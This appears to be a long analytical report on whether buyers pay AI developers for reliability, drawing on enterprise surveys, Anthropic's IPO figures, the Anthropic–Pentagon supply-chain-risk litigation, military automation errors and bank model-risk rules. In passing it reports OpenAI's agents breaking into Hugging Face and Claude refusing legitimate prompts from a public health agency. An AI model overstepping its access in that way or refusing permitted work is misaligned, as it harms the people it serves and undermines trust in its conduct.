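Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report a survey of 100 senior executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies. All three work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, and disclose that it has invested in OpenAI. In their survey, 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. The survey also found that 81% had three or more families of models "in testing or production", but because that figure includes models still being tested, many of these companies may depend on only one or two families.

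The sample was not random, and it included only companies already deploying AI. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points around Anthropic's 44%. The survey also predates the security incidents of summer 2026.

Executives mostly said they chose models for their capabilities. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives cited its models' rapid improvement. OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, which companies had adopted early, and Wang and colleagues think being first helped it.

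Companies do cite reliability as a reason for choosing a model, but usually as part of a more capable product. Fifty-four percent of respondents said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up adoption. They cited faster results, easier integration and greater trust because the models were accurate. These buyers could get capability and reliability in the same product, as people who expect capability to win would predict.

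About 65% of the companies preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, because of trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Sierra Ventures' *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?* (2026), a survey of more than 100 business leaders by another venture investor, ranked Microsoft first as a supplier of models, at 41%, followed by OpenAI at 24% and Anthropic at 22%. It attributed Microsoft's lead to existing agreements and cloud relationships. The two surveys are not directly comparable, since Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, but both suggest that a safer model from an unfamiliar company would start at a disadvantage.

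A company can get more reliable service by buying from several developers, even if none of them improves its own. If two services are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, a company that can switch between them will be without service only 0.01% of the time. a16z (2025) found that companies bought from several developers mainly because different models were better at different tasks, and partly to avoid depending on one supplier.

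### Anthropic's sales as evidence

Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports, from the company's S-1, that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The filing also shows that the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) adds that these customers include over half of the Fortune 500.

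Anthropic brought in $11.56 billion in the second quarter, with an operating profit of $974 million, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Its spending on safety has not prevented rapid growth or a profitable quarter. This weakens the argument that a careful developer must fall behind, but it doesn't show that safety attracted the customers.

The most promising figure for the safety explanation is Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900%. Customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who had left or cut back. That growth may reflect reliability, since companies seldom give far more work to a product that keeps failing.

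But spending can also rise because a model is unreliable. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, so they earn more from an agent that needs five attempts at a task than from one that succeeds on the first. Software Strategies Blog (2026) describes a Gartner forecast that agents will account for half of revenue from generative AI models by 2030, up from 5% in 2025, and names repeated validation steps as one source of the extra computing. A ninefold increase probably reflects both trust in Claude and the cost of checking work that customers do not fully trust, along with many more users.

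Coding explains Anthropic's gain in share of spending better than safety does. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to coding, which uses a lot of tokens. Programmers can easily check code before it takes effect, so growth in coding is weak evidence of what a bank or hospital would pay to avoid errors that nobody catches.

Low prices explain little of Anthropic's success. In the a16z survey, 75% of its customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, and far fewer used its older, cheaper models. Its focus on businesses has probably helped, since a company running agents all day uses far more tokens than a person asking occasional questions. Selling through cloud providers that companies already use has probably helped too, although Microsoft seems to benefit from that more than Anthropic does.

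The third quarter is a rough test of these explanations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. If buyers were choosing Anthropic mainly for its reputation for safety, its sales should have done especially well in the following months. Zvi cites a Bloomberg report that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which is not in the S-1. That would mean growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. He attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models becoming less useful in practice relative to their rivals, customers' dislike of several Opus releases, problems with data retention for Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

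That favours the capability explanation, though not decisively. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew by about $5.2 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before, and summer may be a slow season. The company had also disclosed security incidents involving its own models in July, so a worried customer had no obviously safer alternative. The totals include any business Anthropic lost or gained through its dispute with the Pentagon.

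### OpenAI's sales after the incidents

OpenAI has not published a comparable prospectus, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that its share sale is now expected next year. Press reports put its annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August 2026. At the end of September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A rise of up to 75% in about six weeks would be extraordinary even for this industry, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. The figures suggest that sales kept rising after the incidents but are too uncertain to show by how much.

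Sales could rise even if customers care about safety. Hugging Face suffered the break-in, while an airline using OpenAI's models to handle refunds had the same service as before, so a buyer concerned only with its own losses had little reason to leave. Astra's release in September also gave customers a new reason to spend.

A revenue total can also hide the loss of customers. If banks that provide 5% of a developer's revenue all left after an incident, while every other customer spent 20% more, revenue would still rise by 14%. An analyst would need separate figures for banks to see how they reacted.

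### How a premium for reliability would show

The clearest sign that buyers value reliability would be their paying more for the more reliable of two equally capable models. Suppose an airline can choose between two models that each get 90% of refunds right. The first doesn't flag any of its errors, while the second flags half of them and passes those cases to a clerk. If an unflagged error costs $50 and a hand-back costs nothing, the second model saves the airline $2.50 per task. If the first model costs $1 per task and airlines pay $1.50 for the second, the extra 50 cents is a reliability premium. If they won't pay the premium, they either can't see the difference or don't believe it will last.

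List prices don't show whether companies pay extra for reliability, because large customers negotiate discounts and a higher price may reflect speed, privacy or a bigger model. The closest published evidence is about capability. Wang and colleagues report that when a closed model costs more overall than one companies can download and run themselves, its greater capability justifies the expense.

Companies may increasingly be able to choose between equally capable models. Computer Weekly's *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking* (2026) reports that the leading models are converging in ability, and Gartner's analysts advise companies to work on their data and processes instead of chasing the newest release. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, see a few developers pulling ahead of the rest. If Gartner is right, developers will need to sell something other than capability, and reliability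 and price are obvious candidates.

Switching after an incident would also be informative if the incident hurt customers and involved only one developer. Analysts could compare that developer's customers who were exposed to the failure with those who weren't. After an agent deletes a database, for instance, they could compare companies whose agents can change live data with companies that use the model only for drafting. If 10% of the exposed group moved work elsewhere within six months and 7% of the others did, the incident might account for the three-percentage-point difference.

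Counting cancelled accounts would miss much of the work that companies move between models. A company that uses three model families can move its payments work to another model and keep the original account for drafting emails. The data firm Yipit tracks AI suppliers across a panel of about 1,000 companies, but a count of which suppliers each company uses would not show this change. Analysts would need each supplier's share of the work, preferably by type of task.

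Another sign would be companies keeping an older model because it is steadier. Some of OpenAI's customers keep older models, and Wang and colleagues say this is because the older models often "work well enough". That might mean the customers have learned where the old model fails and trust it, but it might equally mean that nobody has had time to test a replacement, or that the old one is cheaper. If a company declined a free, fully tested upgrade, that would be much better evidence that it valued steadiness.

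In the a16z survey, 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or its Pro version in production, while 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. OpenAI's customers had less time to upgrade, since Sonnet 4.5 went on sale in September 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, so the lower figure may not mean they are more loyal to old models. Nearly half of OpenAI's customers adopted GPT-5.2 within weeks, which suggests that many large companies are in a hurry to upgrade.

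No published data on contracts, prices or switching appear to isolate how much extra buyers pay for reliability. Private contracts may include such a premium, but there is almost no public evidence that AI developers can charge more for reliability alone, though there is good evidence that they can for capability.

### What buyers can get in writing

Buyers who cannot judge reliability before they sign could ask the seller to guarantee it. In the earlier hospital example, a dependable diagnostic tool was worth 100, an undependable one was worth 40, and the dependable one cost 80 to build. Suppose a guarantee to pay for errors would cost the dependable seller 5 and the undependable seller 70. The dependable seller can offer the guarantee, charge close to 100 and still make a profit. If the undependable seller offered the same guarantee, it would keep only 30 before building costs, so it does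 better to sell without one for 40. The hospital can therefore identify the dependable tool by its guarantee.

The guarantees that AI developers have offered cover risks other than wrong answers. OpenAI's Scale Tier plan promises 99.9% availability to customers who buy capacity in advance, which still allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year and does not cover accuracy. In November 2023 OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its models' output, and Anthropic extended similar protection to its commercial customers in January 2024. This protection matters to a publisher or a software company, but it would not have covered Jake Moffatt's refund, because his claim was about incorrect information rather than copyright.

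Neither company is publicly known to offer a standard contract with a maximum error rate. One reason is that the rate depends on the customer's data, instructions and tools, so the two sides could dispute who caused a mistake. Another is the expense of compensating customers. If a developer charged $1 per task and paid $50 for each silent error, compensation at a 5% error rate would average $2.50 per task, more than the whole price. At 0.5% it would average 25 cents, which the developer could add to the price. Developers will therefore be able to afford error guarantees only when errors are rare or cheap, unless insurers take on part of the risk.

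A buyer who can't get a guarantee can insist on proof. In *Key Takeaways From AI Implementation Dispute Resolution Roundtable At Loeb's AI Summit*, Hollander (2026) advises companies to see a demonstration on their own business processes and check the results against their own data before signing. He then recommends running the new system alongside the old one for work such as payroll, and getting an independent review before relying on it. His law firm, Loeb & Loeb, handles disputes over failed software projects, so it has mostly seen projects that went wrong.

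Hollander also advises buyers to confirm that comparable companies have already used the exact version on offer. Buyers who follow this advice cannot buy a model in its first months on sale, so they would give a developer a reason to keep selling and supporting an older version after releasing a more capable one.

Long support matters because each new version of a model can fail in new ways, so buyers have to test it again. A hospital would need about 3,000 test cases to show a failure rate below one in a thousand. If each case took ten minutes of a clinician's time, testing a new version would take 500 hours. The hospital would have to repeat this every year if the developer replaced the model annually, but five years of support for each version would reduce the average to 100 hours a year.

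Customers have struggled with the pace of change in AI for some time. Gartner listed reliability and the frequency of model updates among the problems that users of generative AI had experienced (quoted in THE Journal, *Gartner*, 2024). It also forecast that by 2030 half of enterprises will face delayed AI upgrades or rising maintenance costs, because they built AI systems quickly without planning for their upkeep (reported in Insurance-Canada.ca, *Gartner Identifies Critical GenAI Blind Spots That CIOs Must Urgently Address*, 2025).

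Developers give short notice by comparison. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. One full-time reviewer works fewer than 350 hours in that time, so the hospital would need at least two to finish its tests. A developer could find out how much such customers value stability by offering to keep a model unchanged for five years at a surcharge, and could publish how many accept.

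## Defence: when the buyer counts guardrails as unreliability

The Pentagon wanted a guarantee from Anthropic that it could use Claude for any lawful purpose, not a guarantee that Claude's answers would be correct. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one of them because it thought Claude made too many mistakes for that use. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued.

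### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version tailored to national-security work, and that July its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements worth up to the same amount that summer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for Top Secret work. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

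In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

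Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and end dealings with it, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply something essential to national security.

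In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as indispensable. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. He wrote that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would make that worse. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, mostly because of the risk of errors.

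More than an hour before the deadline expired, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then banned companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and Washington, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

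Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

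On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

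### Errors and refusals

Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He meant that they make mistakes, which could kill American troops or civilians. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

The Pentagon was worried about refusal risk. Commanders who plan around a tool need to know that it will be available. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued in his four-page memo justifying the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He says a vendor that reserves control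 over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty".

The refund-desk comparison shows why both sides could be talking about reliability yet want opposite things. There, a case that the cautious System B handed back was worth nothing, because a clerk could settle it later. An air-defence crew with a missile on its way can't wait. Suppose a hand-back now causes a loss of *H*, while a silent error still causes a loss of *L*. B hands back 30% of its tasks and makes 4.5 percentage points fewer silent errors than System A. It can therefore be worth more only if 0.3*H* is less than 0.045*L*, which means the loss from a hand-back must be less than 15% of the loss from an error. If a hand-back is as harmful as an error, B is the worse purchase however high the stakes.

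Other military work favours caution. When software that proposes people as targets refers a doubtful case to an officer, the strike may happen ten minutes later or not at all, whereas a mistaken strike kills the wrong person. The relative harm of errors and refusals varies by task, but the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about a single clause that would cover every task.

Anthropic's two limits were contractual, and the California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the software cannot intervene. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. A new version has to pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before it is used in operations.

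Anthropic could still train its next model to decline certain tasks, or tell a contractor that a planned use would break the terms. Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If he remembered the offer correctly, any commander would have reason to reject it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

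### How the courts read the same evidence

Two episodes provided most of the evidence that Claude might let the military down. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy afterwards. In the other episode, an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

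The D.C. Circuit's majority gave these episodes much more weight. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), says the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They accepted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

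The majority also had to decide whether openly training a model to decline tasks counts as a supply chain risk. The statute it applied covers the risk that someone might sabotage a product, slip harmful functions into it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" its own product without meaning any harm, so Anthropic's good faith made no difference. Lin applied a different statute, which refers to an "adversary", and held that it does not cover an American company enforcing its contract terms.

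| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No, under a differently worded statute |
| Did the evidence justify fear of a refusal? | No: Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests new ones | Yes: Claude had refused tasks, and Anthropic could train in more limits |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term |
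| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the decision |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it, such as sabotage, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must either give in to the Secretary or risk being labelled a national-security threat. The article adds that the ruling could reach ordinary software, because a vendor that can suspend an account for non-payment can also deny the government access.

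The majority's argument about contracts was stronger than its argument about risk. A military may reasonably decline to build a weapon that depends on a supplier who disagrees with it about the weapon's use. But there was little evidence that Claude would fail in battle. The public health agency was not using the military version, and the executive's question did not stop anything. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to every large language model. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other such model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

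The judges' disagreement about motive affects what other developers can learn from the case. If the majority is right, a customer rejected a supplier over a contract term. If Lin is right, much of the response was punishment for speaking out, and a buyer with no political quarrel might have handled the same guardrail quietly. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with, but it fits Lin's view that negotiations and punishment were proceeding side by side.

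### What Anthropic lost

The agreement was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its ceiling was $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly, which is less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the second quarter of 2026.

The ban on contractors threatened much more of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic told the California court that the full restrictions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the designation made Anthropic's refusal at least 20 times as expensive as losing the agreement alone. Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, because it was asking the court to block the measures. Lin's injunction then prevented some of the damage.

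Some of the losses had already occurred. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of being associated with the company.

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 1 September. The department had a strong incentive to leave, but on 11 September, more than six months after the order, it was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

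The ban bars contractors from using Claude to perform a covered contract, but it is still unclear whether that includes a company-wide accounting tool that runs on Claude. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove all Anthropic products to be safe. However, Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

Anthropic's revenue still rose steeply in the first half of 2026, and it went public on 19 November, raising about $81.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Neither those totals nor any other published figures identify businesses that bought Claude because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon. The Claude app reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in America within days of the break with the Pentagon, but free downloads bring in no revenue by themselves. The known effects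 on business customers were worried enquiries and at least one lost contract.

The government also kept using the products it had denounced. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, says the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, news reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of what it could do. Some officials were willing to work with the vendor despite its guardrails when a model had an ability they badly wanted. This is some of the better evidence in the dispute for the view that buyers put capability ahead of safety.

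### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. Axios had reported a few days earlier that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for work on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

Yet OpenAI also claims to have limits. In a July statement, it said its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two limits are very close to the exceptions that led to Anthropic losing its place.

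The difference is that OpenAI's contract ties its limits to law and Pentagon policy. The wording that OpenAI published when it announced the deal allows all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. American policy permits some fully autonomous weapons after a review, so this clause restricts the Pentagon much less than Anthropic's flat ban. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if those later change. If so, the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its rules, but it would still have written the original ones. Amodei, who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, told his staff in a leaked memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

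OpenAI's arrangement may give it more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI said in February that its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that it operates and cleared OpenAI staff involved. Claude Gov had no software that could intervene. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who had the right to decide which lawful tasks were acceptable than about whether a vendor's system might stop a task. If it had cared only about the risk of a task being stopped, OpenAI's setup should have worried it too.

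Michael's later remarks fit this reading, but they describe much broader bans than the two in the court record. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He may have been thinking of the standard commercial terms for contractors, which are stricter than the military ones.

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

America's main policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

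The developer of an autonomous weapon must show in realistic tests that it works as intended against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander has set. If it cannot, it must abstain by breaking off the attack or get instructions from an operator. So the Pentagon already requires guardrails on autonomous weapons and treats them as part of making a weapon dependable, provided that the Pentagon sets them itself.

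Most weapons that would choose and attack targets without further human input also need approval from three senior officials before development, and again before troops receive them. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three in the first round. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Officials have to make failures unlikely and limit the consequences, but they decide case by case how unlikely is enough. The directive is therefore open to Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that nobody has publicly settled how safe is safe enough.

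Language models used for planning or intelligence get less scrutiny than weapons. Federal law requires large weapons programmes to complete operational tests before full production, but a subscription to a model doesn't usually count as one. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the office that oversees those tests by about half. According to the California court, before a new Claude model went into use, testers gave it prompts imitating real work and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. The court did not mention a pass mark.

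Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves little time for even that testing. One of its main criteria for purchases is whether a vendor can deliver its latest models within 30 days of public release, and it argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The 500 hours of testing in the earlier hospital example would take three full-time testers about a month, so a team that size could properly test only one task by the deadline. A model that serves hundreds of different offices would need far more testers, or most of its uses would go ahead with little evidence about errors.

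### When armed forces acted on errors

Armed forces have sometimes restricted or dropped automated systems that made mistakes, although most documented cases involve simpler software than a language model. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that crews had run the system largely automatically. It recommended giving operators more control, which in practice meant accepting slower reactions in exchange for fewer errors.

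In August 2025 Reuters reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for drone boats. The pause followed accidents during tests. This is unusually direct evidence of demand for reliability, because a military customer withheld money after a product failed. But a pause can also reflect cost or scheduling problems, and the Pentagon did not publish a maximum error rate that the software had exceeded.

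Armed forces have also accepted high error rates. Bloomberg reported in 2024 on tests of Maven, a Pentagon system that picks out objects in images from drones and satellites. Soldiers identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The army kept Maven despite its lower accuracy because it was much faster, and had people approve its suggestions.

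Human review works better when the software flags answers that may be wrong. In 2021, an Air Force general described an experimental missile-recognition program that did well on images taken from a familiar angle. On images from a different angle, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. An officer who reviewed only the answers it marked as uncertain would have missed most of the errors.

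The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli army officers approved wide use of Lavender, a program that rated Palestinians in Gaza as possible militants, after a check of several hundred cases found it about 90% accurate. If the report is right, the army used the program knowing that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked was the wrong person. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts make their own checks.

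The errors that led to restrictions in these cases endangered the buyer's own forces or its allies, while those that Lavender's users reportedly accepted harmed people who were neither. These few cases cannot establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect if a military's demand for reliability depended partly on who gets hurt.

### Are the risks overstated?

There are good reasons to think that fears about generative AI in the military go beyond how it is actually used. The radio station WFMD reported that a Pentagon spokesman denied the department had any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement. Amodei himself listed Claude's main uses as intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In much of this work, a person reads the output before anyone acts on it. Language models are also too slow for many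 weapons, which use specialised guidance software instead. On this view, existing tests, reviews and laws of war already cover the dangerous cases, and a vendor's ban adds paperwork and uncertainty without making anybody safer.

This argument is persuasive about the near future. Amodei himself said the two exceptions had not hindered the military's use of Claude, so they probably were not preventing much harm. But if the Pentagon had no plans for either use, it could have accepted the exceptions without giving up anything it wanted to do. Both sides were bargaining over decisions they might want to make later, when models are more capable and a war may be under way.

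Human review is also weaker protection than it sounds. The experiment described by Bengio and colleagues found that people correct an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when correcting takes effort, and a planning staff in wartime has little time. A model that drafts a list of targets can contribute to a wrong strike even though an officer signs the order. Neither Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons nor the Pentagon's directive would necessarily prevent that mistake, because a person still makes the final decision.

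### Whose limits a military will accept

Military buyers want fewer errors. Their rules require realistic testing, and they have restricted systems that killed friendly troops or crashed in trials. But they mostly pursue reliability through their own tests and human approval, and they often buy error-prone systems whose speed or capability outweighs the errors. No public evidence shows the Pentagon paying more for a language model because it makes fewer mistakes. Hegseth's demand for the newest models within 30 days suggests that, for now, the Pentagon puts speed first.

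The Pentagon gave up a model whose performance it praised, and spent more than six months replacing it, to avoid two vendor-imposed limits that had not yet got in its way. Its deal with OpenAI suggests that it objected less to what the limits covered than to a supplier setting them independently. A developer hoping to sell a cautious model to armed forces would therefore do better to offer controls that commanders can set for each mission, with published error and refusal rates. Such controls could prevent accidents, but they would not stop a government from deliberately using the model against the public.

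The Pentagon is an unusual customer. A bank that dislikes a vendor's terms cannot forbid its other suppliers to deal with that vendor, and it must also satisfy its own regulators. The designation may still influence developers more than the lost contract did, because it shows that any company with government business could lose other customers over a guardrail too. To judge whether switching made the military's AI more reliable, outsiders would need results from the same tests on Claude Gov and its replacements, with wrong answers and refusals counted separately. The Pentagon has not published any.

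## Banking: rules that reward models which can be checked

Banks had to justify their statistical models to supervisors long before commercial language models were available. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on "model risk", the danger of losing money by acting on a wrong or misused calculation. The guidance shaped how large banks approved models for the next fifteen years. Rules like these should favour a modest model that a bank can check over a frontier model that nobody fully understands.

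### How a bank approves a model

Suppose a bank wants a new model to screen payments for fraud. It first adds the model to an inventory of all models in use or under development, then rates how much depends on it. A model that screens every payment gets a full review, while one that predicts how many people will visit a branch may need little more than an inventory entry.

Next, SR 11-7 asked banks to have the model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its passing. Validators question the assumptions behind the design, then run the model on data that its developers never used, preferably from a later period. To test a fraud screen, they could run it on last spring's payments and compare the payments it flagged with those that customers later disputed. Supervisors call this work "effective challenge", and validators need enough influence in the bank to delay a launch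 that other managers want.

Approval covers a stated use. If the bank validated the model on card purchases and now wants it to screen business transfers, it has to analyse the new use first. After the launch, staff keep comparing the model's alarms with real frauds, because criminals change their methods. When the results fall outside limits the bank has set, it recalibrates the model, rebuilds it or stops using it. SR 11-7 called for model-risk staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and for banks to review every model at least once a year.

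This procedure works best where the bank eventually learns the right answer. It usually does with fraud, since many victims complain within weeks. Lending is harder, because the bank finds out over several years which borrowers default but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a wrongful refusal may never be detected. A language model's summary of a long contract has no later outcome to compare it with, so someone has to read the contract to validate the summary.

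### A fraud screen with fewer false alarms

Checking two models against past payments can lead a bank to choose the one that catches less fraud. In this illustration, the bank handles one million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Model A wrongly stops 1% of the honest payments and Model B 0.1%. Each fraud caught saves the bank 500, and each false alarm costs it 10 in staff time and lost goodwill.

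| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 800 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real frauds | 8% | 44% |
| Fraud losses avoided | 450,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Net value | 350,100 | 390,010 |

B misses twice as many frauds as A, but at 10 per false alarm it is still worth 39,910 more. A saves 50,000 by catching 100 more frauds but raises 8,991 more false alarms, so it is worth more than B only if a false alarm costs less than about 5.56. The choice also depends on the size of the frauds. With false alarms at 10, A is worth more once the average fraud caught saves more than about 899, so a bank that handles large business transfers might prefer A, while a card issuer might prefer B.

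Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, with the sender's and recipient's banks splitting the cost. If the bank in the example bears only half of each loss, a caught fraud saves it 250 and A's break-even falls to about 2.78 per false alarm. A rule that made the bank bear the whole loss would push it back towards the more sensitive model.

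Some of the harm from a false alarm falls on the customer, who may be stuck at a petrol station with a blocked card. Suppose the bank bears only 4 of the 10 and the customer bears the other 6. A bank that looks only at its own accounts would then choose A, which earns it 14,036 more than B but wrongly stops ten times as many people. B is still better by 39,910 when the customers' losses count too.

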